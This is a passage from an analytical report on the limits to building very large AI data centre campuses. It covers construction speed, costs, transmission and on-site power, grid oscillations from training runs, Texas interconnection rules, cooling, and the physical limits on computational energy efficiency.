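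Skilled labour is another bottleneck, because the work needs electricians, pipefitters and welders in one place at the same time. Gulf News reported that OpenAI expects the Ohio site to create 35,000 temporary construction jobs over six years. Pike County has only about 27,000 people, so even if far fewer than 35,000 workers are there at once, most will have to come from elsewhere and will need housing.

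### How long it takes

Dated images in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* show the usual order of work. Land clearing began in April 2023, and the first two buildings were running thirty months later. Another building had most of its roof by October 2025 and all its visible mechanical equipment by February 2026, but didn't start operating until June. Engineers probably spent much of those last months commissioning the building, which means testing the power, cooling and computers, first separately and then together under load. A finished roof is therefore weak evidence that a building is nearly ready. At New Carlisle, two buildings had complete roofs while contractors were still installing the generators and cooling around them.

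Colossus 1 is famous for how quickly xAI built it, but xAI started with an existing building. It put 100,000 GPUs into a closed Electrolux factory in Memphis (measuredai, *xAI's Colossus Cluster*), so it didn't have to build the foundations, steel frame or roof. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that xAI erected Colossus 1 "from scratch in 122 days", but that figure leaves out the factory's original construction. Colossus 2 also began with an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records land clearing beside it in February 2025 and the first cluster running that October, nearly eight months later. SpaceX gives a figure of 91 days for the same cluster, presumably counting from a later stage.

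New Carlisle better shows what a builder can do on open farmland. Amazon began construction there in September 2024 and had seven of thirty planned buildings running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Amazon used many smaller, similar buildings, which crews can work on in parallel. Abilene grew in the same way, from about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 to just over a million in November 2026. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years across the sites Epoch AI tracks.

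These rates allow a rough check on the announced sites. After its first cluster, Colossus 2 added about 1,000 MW of IT power in a little over thirteen months, or 75 MW a month. At that pace, the 4.25 GW planned for Ohio would take almost five years. The plan allows six years for construction (Shillcock, 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*), which looks realistic, but the full site would probably not be running before the early 2030s. To fill it in two years, the builders would have to work more than twice as fast as SpaceX did in Memphis.

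### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. About two thirds goes on servers and networks, whichever chips the site uses. The estimate leaves out the power plant, whose cost depends on how much electricity the site needs.

| Part | Billion dollars per GW of IT power |
|---|---|
| Servers and network | 26 |
| Buildings, land, cooling, electrical equipment | 12 |
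| Gas power plant | about 3.6 to 5 |

The last row is based on two projects. The 9.2 GW plant for the Ohio site would cost $33 billion, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease OH Data Center* (2026). That is $3.6 billion per gigawatt of generation. Entergy's seven plants would cost a little over $3 billion per gigawatt. Each gigawatt of computers needs 1.2 to 1.4 GW at the site boundary, and a builder that wants spare generators will pay more.

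Based on Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's first 4.25 GW would cost about $160 billion, excluding the power plant. *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center* reports that SpaceX's price for Colossus 3 is $50 billion. The most likely explanation for the difference is that SpaceX's price excludes the chips. At $12 billion per gigawatt, construction for 4.3 GW of computers would cost $52 billion, and chips and networks would add about $110 billion.

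Because the chips cost far more than the buildings, delay is expensive once the chips have arrived. If GPUs lose their value evenly over five years (a common but rough assumption), a gigawatt of idle GPUs loses more than $400 million a month. A developer can therefore afford to pay a lot for faster construction or temporary power.

### Delays and opposition

Several large projects have already had setbacks. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, though the site is now the largest on Epoch AI's list for 2028. One of the gas plants for Hyperion has gone over its original budget (Hawkins, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*, November 2026). Other plans have failed because of their electricity supply. Regulators blocked Amazon from buying nearly 1 GW from a neighbouring nuclear plant, and a Meta plan for nuclear power fell through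 after a rare bee species was discovered (Bye, *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*).

In November 2026 environmental regulators in Mississippi found that SpaceXAI had started building a data centre there without the necessary permits, according to KJZZ's *SpaceX is behind proposed data center in Cochise County* (2026). The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing over noise and emissions from the gas turbines that power the company's existing sites.

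In a March 2026 Gallup poll, more than 70% of Americans opposed building data centres near their homes. *SpaceX proposes massive data center in southern Arizona* reports that nearly 300 people came to the company's meeting in Cochise County on 4 November. Some heckled from the start, while others welcomed the jobs and tax revenue. Opposition doesn't always persuade officials. In January 2026, after hours of public comment, the town council of Marana, also in southern Arizona, approved the rezoning for a data centre with no votes against, according to ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward*. One opponent hoped to force a referendum, which could still delay the project by months.

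### What grows faster than the site

The steel, pipes, floor area and chips a site needs grow roughly in proportion to its power, but the land it needs can grow more slowly. Epoch AI measured the Abilene campus from satellite images and plans and found that it covers 3.5 square kilometres, with the eight computing buildings taking up about a tenth of that. Colossus 3 would have about five times Abilene's IT power on slightly less land.

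The total length of power cable on a campus can grow faster than the number of buildings. If one central substation feeds every building by its own cable, a campus with five times as many buildings at the same density needs five times as many cables. Each cable is on average √5, or about 2.2, times as long, so the total length rises about elevenfold. Builders can avoid most of this increase by using several substations, each serving its own group of buildings, so cable length sets no firm limit on the size of a campus.

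Grid upgrades are harder to avoid once a site needs more power than the local grid can spare. SpaceX's application includes $3.6 billion of upgrades, and the investors in Ohio have promised at least $4.2 billion. The seven plants in Louisiana come with 240 miles of transmission lines, according to Straight Arrow News' *In race for AI data centers, regulators move to fast-track Louisiana gas*. In August, a consumer group put the transmission investment for that project at $13 billion, according to WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026), although Entergy's application had implied only about $5 billion for everything besides the plants.

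Larger sites also take longer to build, mostly because of permits. Bye says a new transmission line typically takes about ten years, and describes one between Kansas and Indiana that was stalled for more than a decade by holdouts among 1,700 landowners. Larger sites also need the consent of more public bodies, any of which can refuse. If five bodies each had an independent 90% chance of approving a project, it would have a 59% chance of getting through. Real decisions are hardly independent, but each additional approval still lowers the odds. Bye notes that developers of power projects often apply in several places at once because they expect some refusals, but few places could supply 5 GW.

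## Electricity for a single site

Supplying 5 GW to one site requires a big enough power station, as well as transmission lines, a substation and campus cabling that can each carry that much power. The stage with the least capacity limits the whole supply.

### From the power station to the rack

The voltage changes several times between the generator and the chips, because the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, the same power needs a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much heat in the same wire. The generator of a large gas turbine produces electricity at 13 to 19 kilovolts (kV), and transformers raise this to several hundred kilovolts for long distances. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement on a campus, in which a 34.5 kV network carries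 power to the data halls and transformers at each hall lower the voltage to 480 volts. Power supplies then convert the electricity to direct current for the chips.

| Stage | Voltage | Current for 1 GW | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | 345 kV | 1,700 amperes | stability over long distances, other customers' demand |
| Cables across the campus | 34.5 kV | 17,000 amperes | the number of cables and transformers |
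| Data hall | 480 V | 1.2 million amperes | losses and the bulk of the copper |

At 480 volts the current is so large that the final transformers have to stand beside the data halls. A 34.5 kV circuit carrying 600 amperes delivers 36 MW, about enough for one hall, so a 1 GW campus needs 28 such circuits. A bigger campus needs proportionally more halls, circuits and transformers, and nothing obvious stops a builder from adding them. Builders do face a long wait for transformers, but it is fairly recent. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) cites a federal advisory council that put the wait at two to five years in 2024, up from less than one year in 2020.

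The limits outside the fence are harder to get round. Epoch AI put the strongest American transmission corridors, which have two circuits at 765 kV, at 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. On a long alternating-current line, stability sets the limit well before the wires overheat. The power one circuit carries is

P = (V² ÷ X) × sin δ,

where V is the voltage, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and δ is the angle by which the voltage at the far end lags behind. Operators keep δ well below 90°, the point at which the two ends fall out of step. Such a line has a reactance of about a third of an ohm per kilometre, so 300 km of it has 100 ohms. At an angle of 30°, one circuit then carries 2.9 GW and two carry 5.9 GW.

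These are properties of the line, so the figure is as valid in 2026 as in 2025. But a site may get much less, because grid operators plan for the failure of any one circuit. A campus at the end of a single corridor could count on only about 3 GW. Utilities can add circuits or equipment that offsets some of the reactance. They can also build direct-current lines, which don't have this stability limit. Epoch AI notes that some direct-current lines abroad carry over 10 GW.

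The estimate that the best existing gas plant has about 800 MW to spare needs more caution. Epoch AI calculated it for Rock Springs in Maryland by comparing the plant's capacity with its average output in 2024. Rock Springs produced only 2% of what it could have, because it runs when local demand peaks. Its spare capacity therefore disappears when the grid is shortest of power, and a data centre next door could rely on it only by using less power at those times. The estimate also excludes new plants, which developers in Ohio and Louisiana intend to use for their electricity.

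Epoch AI reported that connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months. Norris and colleagues cited waits as long as seven to ten years at some utilities, and in 2026 Newkirk and colleagues still found waits of more than five years in some regions. These are the slow cases, and Microsoft had Fairwater Atlanta running thirty months after it began clearing the land, although it may well have requested the connection much earlier.

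### Making electricity on site

A developer with its own generators can start before the grid is ready. xAI powered the first stage of Colossus 1 with gas turbines. By 2025, according to Epoch AI, the site used grid electricity when other demand was low and its own generators at peak times. The company repeated the approach for Colossus 2, with turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from Memphis. At its present size, Colossus 2 probably needs 1.5 to 1.7 GW at the site boundary.

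New gas turbines have waiting lists of four to seven years, depending on the model, according to Newkirk and colleagues. A developer can avoid the wait by renting existing units, but these are often small machines that turn only 35 to 40% of the gas's energy into electricity. Large plants that also use their exhaust heat reach 55% or more.

The Ohio project's 9.2 GW gas plant, at full output and 55% efficiency, would burn about 37 million cubic metres of gas a day, or roughly 1.5% of US gas consumption. That is most of what a large interstate pipeline carries. The country has enough gas, but the site would need a pipeline of that size or several smaller ones.

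OpenAI's first 4.25 GW of computers would need only 5 to 6 GW from this plant. Some of the remaining capacity could serve the optional second stage, and some is reserve. A site that makes its own power needs a lot of reserve. Suppose a 1 GW site has ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. All ten would be available only 60% of the time. With twelve turbines, the site would have full power 98% of the time, and with thirteen, 99.7%. On a grid, hundreds of power plants share this reserve, so each customer pays for less of it. The investors' promise to spend billions on grid upgrades in Ohio suggests that they don't intend to run the site without the grid.

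Turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, so their owner needs an air permit, normally before construction begins. The permit is one of the few limits that constrain a single site more than several separate sites, because all the exhaust enters the same local air. Neighbours may contest the turbines long after the computers are running, as the lawsuit over SpaceX's existing turbines shows.

Solar panels and batteries avoid both the wait for gas turbines and their exhaust. Newkirk and colleagues compared them with gas and the grid across the United States, adding to the price of electricity the value of the computing lost while a developer waits for it. Solar was rarely the cheapest on electricity price alone. Once they counted the waiting time, a solar and battery system that runs on direct current throughout was the cheapest option they modelled in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants could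 be built faster. But land becomes a serious problem for a site that needs several gigawatts. A steady 1 GW takes about 5 GW of panels, which cover roughly 100 square kilometres, nearly thirty times the area of the Abilene campus.

It is hard to say how much AI computing runs off-grid today, because sites that start on turbines often add a grid connection later and keep both. In 2025, Epoch AI gave examples with hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power and knew of no plan for more than 1 GW. Plans have since grown, and Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, counts an off-grid Chevron plant for Microsoft among the Texas projects that are actually going ahead.

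### Why demand swings

In a synchronous run, all the GPUs calculate and then wait for the all-reduce at about the same times. When a GPU starts waiting, its power draw falls from close to its maximum to close to its idle level. For an H100, the drop is about 80% and almost instantaneous, according to *EasyRider* (2026). When 100,000 GPUs switch together, their total power draw varies by 100,000 times as much as that of one GPU. If they switched independently, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically vary by about 300 times as much as one GPU.

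*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a large training job on H100 racks. Most of the energy in the power swings lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (hertz). The low end is one swing every five seconds, about the length of a training step in a very large run. The engineers also write that swings in large jobs can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, but that is a general statement, not a measurement from this job.

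The frequency matters as much as the size. Parts of a power grid have natural frequencies, and regular pushes at one of them can build up a large oscillation from a modest cause. Choukse and colleagues list three ranges:

- Below 1 hertz, regions at opposite ends of long transmission lines can swing against each other.
- From about 1 to 2.5 hertz, so can generators in the same plant or in neighbouring ones.
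- From about 7 hertz upwards, the shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth until the metal tires or breaks.

The measured swings fall mostly in the first two ranges. Faster swings, at 5 to 30 hertz, can also occur within the busy part of a step, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

In January 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation that spread through the grid and lasted until operators took the unit out of service. The source was about 200 MW, and the oscillation caused no serious disruption. If the power demand of 1 GW of computers in one training run dropped by 80%, the swing would be 800 MW, but how much harm a data centre could do is still uncertain. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) refers to grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centres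 to oscillations near 1 hertz, but its demand figures come from a model because measurements from the newest sites weren't public.

When a run stops altogether, its demand disappears at once, and the generators have to slow down or send their power elsewhere. When it restarts, they need between one and ninety minutes to catch up, according to Nvidia. The strain is worst close to the site. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) points to campuses that put up to several gigawatts of synchronised demand on one substation, with transformers and protective equipment designed for smoother industrial loads. Splitting the run between distant sites would relieve the substation but wouldn't necessarily steady the wider grid, because sites that train one model still pause together.

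### Software, chips or batteries

Developers can run useless work when power use dips, make the GPUs change their power draw more slowly, or store energy. The ratings in the last three columns come from Choukse and colleagues.

| Remedy | How it works | Wasted energy | Cost | Meets the strictest grid rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | runs extra calculations while GPUs wait | high | medium | high |
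| GPU power smoothing | holds each GPU above a minimum power and limits its rate of change | high | low | medium |
| Batteries in the racks | charge during pauses, discharge during calculation | low | high | high |

Their software, Firefly, monitors each GPU and starts multiplying matrices whenever activity falls. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it needed many CPU cores to check the GPUs every millisecond, and a fault in it could crash the training program. In a later test on a GB200 cluster of roughly 100 MW, engineers used a lighter program that can draw up to 800 watts. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that this program removed the training pulses completely.

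Nvidia built the second remedy into its GB200 chips. An operator can set a floor of up to 90% of the GPU's rated power, and the chip burns extra power to stay at that level when idle. In a simulation on the recorded H100 readings, this floor raised energy use by 10.5%. For a job that averages 800 MW, that would be an extra 84 MW turned into heat. GPUs can also briefly exceed their rated power by at least 10%, so even the highest floor leaves a range of about 20%, which would still be too much for a utility that allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

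Batteries waste much less, and ordinary steps need little storage. If 1 GW of computers runs at full power for four seconds and then drops to 200 MW for one second, the average is 840 MW. To hold the supply at that level, the batteries deliver 160 MW for four seconds and then absorb 640 MW for one. They store and release 178 kilowatt-hours in each cycle. Spread over nearly 6,900 racks, that is 26 watt-hours each, less than a laptop battery holds.

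A sudden stop requires far more storage than the regular swings. If the utility wants demand to fall evenly over ten minutes, the batteries have to absorb 67 megawatt-hours, or almost 10 kilowatt-hours per rack. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using batteries for the regular swings and the GPUs themselves for the rare long ramps, though they had tested the batteries only in simulation. The rack power supply in *EasyRider* works similarly and spreads an 80% drop over about forty seconds. The swings look like an engineering problem that can be solved at a small cost compared with the price of the chips.

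### A year of changing rules in Texas

The rules for connecting large customers are less predictable. By July 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests to connect 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The grid's record demand, set that month, was 91 GW. Much of the requested load will probably never be built, because a developer can file requests for several places and build in only one. Kern quotes Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

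Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, is meant to remove such requests. Anyone who wants 75 MW or more has to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, show control of the land and commit money before ERCOT studies the project. The law also lets ERCOT tell large customers with their own backup generators to use them in an emergency. If the grid still runs short, utilities have to cut off large customers that connected after 2025, unless their work is critical. The utility commission has until the end of 2026 to write the detailed rules.

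ERCOT intended to study the first group of requests together and asked most applicants for $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For 1 GW that is $50 million, just over a thousandth of the data centre's cost. It might deter a speculator who has only an option on land, but probably not a company that has already ordered its chips.

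On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott stopped all approvals until ERCOT had audited every data centre in the queue, and ERCOT postponed its study. Projects that rely entirely on their own generators may be exempt, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). This possible exemption gave developers another reason to buy turbines. In September, Abbott also asked the state's environmental agency to withhold permits, including the air permits that turbines need.

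The agency went back to normal reviews on 16 November, and its first permit apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at Starbase. ERCOT had finished collecting only one part of the information for the audit, as Kern explains, although FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that ERCOT had told the agency the audit was complete. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) gives 10 December as the audit's completion date and 17 December as the date of the commission's meeting on the results. ERCOT has asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their answers, and by 3 December only six were willing.

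Texas may soon stop connecting data centres again, because the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January. New York began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Such a decision could delay a developer's whole plan by a year if all its capacity is on one campus, but only part of the plan if its sites are spread across several states.

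### Cutting back for a few hours

Grids have room for more data centres if the data centres sometimes use less power. Utilities build for the hottest or coldest hours of the year, but average demand in the 22 US grid regions that Norris and colleagues studied was 53% of the peak. They added a constant new load to nine years of hourly demand in each region and calculated how much of that load would have pushed total demand above the highest seasonal peak on record. They found that the country could add 76 GW if the new customers gave up 0.25% of the energy they could otherwise use in a year.

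In the study, the data centres cut back in about 85 hours a year, usually only in part. In 73 of those hours they could keep at least half their power, and an average cut lasted 1.7 hours. Epoch AI's figure of 22 hours a year, which is 0.25% of 8,760 hours, would be correct if the data centres shut down completely each time.

Such cuts cost little. A gigawatt of servers and networks loses perhaps $5.2 billion of its value each year, so 0.25% of its time is worth $13 million. Even stopping a run completely for all 85 hours would cost about $50 million. Waiting a month for a connection, with the chips already bought, costs more than eight times as much. A training run can also slow down instead of stopping, but the operator has to slow all the GPUs equally, because otherwise the faster ones wait for the slower ones.

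But the 76 GW total is misleading for a single large site, because it is summed over 22 regions and the study ignores whether local lines could deliver the power. Texas accounts for 6.5 GW, a small fraction of the state's queue. PJM, the grid operator for much of the country between Chicago and Washington, has the largest share, 13.3 GW. A campus that needs 6 GW would use nearly half of that at one point on PJM's network. Sites of a few hundred megawatts could use the same capacity much more easily.

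### Where one site becomes harder than several

Above about 1 GW, measured at the site boundary, a single site is probably harder to power than several smaller sites with the same total load. Below that, a developer can look for an existing plant or line with spare capacity. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work", according to Epoch AI. Above about 3 GW, even one of the strongest transmission corridors could not fully supply the site if a circuit failed, so the site needs a second corridor or a large power plant nearby.

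The 1 GW figure isn't firm. It rests on one executive's remark and an indirect estimate of spare capacity at existing plants, and the two largest sites of 2026 have already passed it. The 3 GW figure has better support from physics, but it depends on the length of the transmission line and applies only to a site that brings its power from far away. A developer with enough money can exceed both figures by building the plants and lines for 5 GW in one place, and the main obstacle is the years this takes. The Ohio project will be a good test, because its first phase is due to open in 2028, and a builder who ordered a new turbine today might still be waiting for it then.

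## Heat and the least energy a computation can use

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. A chip computes by charging and discharging wires, and the energy becomes heat in the silicon. The finished model stores none of it, and light leaving through the optical fibres carries away very little. A campus that draws 5 GW must therefore remove about 5 GW of heat for as long as it runs.

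### From the chip to the outside air

In a liquid-cooled rack, a cold plate (a metal block with narrow channels inside) sits on each GPU. Coolant flows through the channels, picks up heat and leaves through a hose. It then usually passes through a heat exchanger, where the heat crosses thin metal walls into a second loop of water that carries it out of the building. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, pipes take the hot water to long rows of radiators beside the building. There, 172 fans, each 20 feet (about 6 metres) across, cool it with outside air, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025).

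Fairwater needs liquid cooling because its racks are so dense. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives about 140 kW per rack and 1,360 kW per row. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026) reports that coolant enters the company's newest racks at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. With the same ten-degree rise, a 140 kW rack needs 3.5 litres of coolant per second. Cooling it with air at that rise would take 12 cubic metres per second, a wind of more than 30 km/h through the rack.

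Builders put up with this because dense racks shorten the cables, which cuts cost and signal delay. But heat density rises faster than cable length falls. Halving the distances on one floor means fitting the same GPUs into a quarter of the area, so each square metre gives off four times as much heat.

Cooling equipment can also use up the floor space that dense racks save. Microsoft designs its racks to work in older, air-cooled buildings too, where a separate unit passes the coolant's heat to the air. ServeTheHome noted that the cooling unit for a GB200 rack took up twice as much aisle space as the rack. Including the cooling unit cuts the density to a third, or less than 50 kW per rack's width. A purpose-built site like Fairwater avoids this by putting most of the cooling plant outside.

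### Water or electricity

Large data centres traditionally use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating some of the hot water. Each litre that evaporates removes about 2.4 megajoules. SlashGear's *Nvidia's New Data Centers Run Way Hotter Than You'd Expect* cites a report that 70 to 80% of the water used for evaporative cooling is lost.

Parker estimates water consumption at roughly 2.6 million gallons, or 10 million litres, per megawatt per year. This is plausible, since a megawatt of heat could evaporate at most 13 million litres in a year, and some of the heat warms the air instead. At that rate, a 1 GW site would consume 27 million litres a day, about as much as 24,000 American homes.

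A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans. The water stays in a closed loop, so none evaporates. Microsoft says that filling the loop at Fairwater takes as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and that the water should last at least six years. The fill is about 8 million litres, less than a cooling tower would consume in a year for a single megawatt. The closed loop cools a little over 90% of the capacity in Wisconsin. Outdoor air cools the remaining servers, with some water used on the hottest days.

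Dry cooling needs more equipment, though. The cooling towers at Google's Omaha building remove about 15 MW per fan. If the 172 fans at Fairwater in Wisconsin serve all of the roughly 370 MW estimated for the site, each removes only about 2 MW.

Dry cooling can also use more electricity than evaporative cooling. Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the air, but a dry cooler always leaves it a few degrees warmer than the air. When the weather is too hot for a dry cooler alone, the site needs chillers, which are large refrigerators. A chiller typically uses one unit of electricity to move about five units of heat, so 1 GW of computers would need an extra 200 MW while chillers handled the full load. This would happen on hot afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

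Warmer coolant reduces the need for chillers. If dry coolers need the coolant to be ten degrees warmer than the air, they can supply it at 45°C until the air reaches 35°C. Parker quotes an Nvidia engineer who expects chillers to be needed for "maybe 1% of the year" in some climates, or about 88 hours. However, Nvidia sells these systems, and Parker concedes that cooling a data centre in Phoenix is very different from cooling one in the Scottish Highlands. Fairwater has one of the largest chiller plants in the world, so its closed loop saves much more water than electricity.

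### What limits cooling at the chip, the rack and the site

At the chip, the difficulty is getting heat out of a small piece of silicon. Its temperature is roughly

T(chip) = T(coolant) + P × R,

where P is the chip's power and R is the thermal resistance between the silicon and the coolant. With coolant at 45°C and a maximum of 95°C for the silicon, there are 50 degrees to work with. A GB200-generation GPU can draw 1,200 watts, so R has to be below 0.042°C per watt.

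Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra would draw 3,600 watts, which requires an R of 0.014. It would have four computing dies instead of two, and doubling the area halves R, to 0.021. Better cooling has to cut that by a third. Tom's Hardware expects new cold plates, and perhaps either immersing the electronics in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity or embedding cooling channels in the chip. Colder coolant would also help, but the site would have to run its chillers more often. If nothing else works, the operator can run each chip more slowly and buy more chips.

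Coolant has to flow faster as a rack's power rises. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack, and Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* describes a planned design at 600 kW. If the coolant warms by ten degrees, that design would need 15 litres per second, about as much as two fire hoses. Faster flow requires bigger pipes and makes leaks matter more, but the cost is modest. Tom's Hardware puts the cooling hardware for a current rack at about $50,000, less than 2% of the $3 million Epoch AI gives for a whole GB200 rack.

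1 GW of heat warms 83,000 cubic metres of air per second by ten degrees. If some of that warm air drifts back into the coolers, they work less well, so a larger site has to spread its coolers out.

Power stations already discard more heat than any planned AI campus would produce. The Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona discards about 8 GW, mostly by evaporating treated wastewater. The Medupi coal plant in South Africa discards more than 5 GW through dry coolers, which is easier than cooling a data centre because the plant's steam is hotter than a data centre's coolant. Engineers could therefore comfortably cool a 5 GW campus. The harder questions are how much water the campus may use and how much electricity its cooling needs on the hottest days.

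### How much energy one FLOP uses

The other way to reduce heat is to get more computation from each joule, the energy that one watt delivers in one second. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW system has a peak rate of 2 × 10²² FLOP per second, so

10¹⁰ joules per second ÷ (2 × 10²² FLOP per second) = 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP.

This includes cooling and other overheads and applies to 8-bit arithmetic at the chips' peak rate. If the site still draws full power at 30% utilisation, each useful FLOP takes about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² joules.

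Physics sets a minimum for one part of this work. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is always 0, so two possible states of the memory have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink in this way, so the surroundings have to gain at least as many, and they do so by absorbing heat. At room temperature the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

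Cooling a chip lowers the minimum energy a computation needs, but the energy used for refrigeration cancels the saving. At −269°C, even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at that temperature and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy. Its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips becomes much smaller once the refrigerator's energy use is included.

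One FLOP on today's machines uses about 170 million times as much energy as the bound for a single bit, but a FLOP involves many bits. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) start from a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. (CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all modern chips.) It has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation. An 8-bit multiplier needs roughly four times as many transistors, so about 120 would switch. If each switch erased one bit at the bound, the multiplication would use 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 1.5 million times less than a FLOP uses today.

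### Why real circuits stay far above the bound

Part of the gap exists because bits must be reliable. Random thermal motion can flip a bit if the energy barrier E between its two states is too low, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) each time. If E equals Landauer's bound, this probability is one half, so the bit would be useless.

An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 5 × 10²⁶ switches in a year. Limiting the expected number of thermal errors to one a year requires an energy barrier, E, of about 61 kT, nearly 90 times the Landauer bound. Keeping to one error a year across a hundred thousand such chips would take only another 12 kT per switch, because the error rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises.

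Wires account for more of the energy, because each transistor that switches also has to charge the wire to the next one. This takes CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. Charging that much wire to 0.7 volts takes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 8,000 times Landauer's bound.

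Moving data farther takes far more energy. Ho and colleagues list about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules for reading one bit from the memory outside the chip, over thirty times their figure for a 16-bit FLOP. A chip can be efficient only if it uses each number many times after fetching it.

### A ceiling for ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues estimate the maximum efficiency of CMOS chips by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires. They give each quantity a range for the best possible chip.

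| Quantity | Today | Best possible chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10⁻¹⁶ joules or more per logic gate | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Wire charged per switch | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Ho and colleagues also assume between 30 and 3,000 switches per 4-bit FLOP. With 300 switches and the geometric midpoint of every other range, the transistors and the wires each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. When they drew values at random from all the ranges, they typically got a lower result, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, because one unfavourable value for either the transistors or the wires is enough to raise the total energy.

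The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the true value could easily be five times higher or lower. It leaves out current that leaks through idle transistors, which Ho and colleagues expect to be negligible. More importantly, it counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and not the longer ones to memory, so a working computer would probably be less efficient than the estimate. It covers digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and do not recover the energy used in each switch. Analogue, optical and reversible computers could have a different limit.

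Ho and colleagues assume that energy per FLOP grows with the square of the number of bits. At 16 bits, this gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. A 100-day run at 1 GW uses 8.6 × 10¹⁵ joules. The last column below assumes 30% utilisation and the same overheads as in Epoch AI's example.

| Arithmetic | Ceiling, FLOP per joule | FLOP if all the energy goes into arithmetic | FLOP with today's utilisation and overheads |
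|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10³⁰ |

With current chips and 8-bit arithmetic, the same site would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a run could be up to about 400 times larger on the same power before reaching the ceiling. At 16 bits it could be about 200 times larger, because today's chips save less energy at low precision than the square rule predicts.

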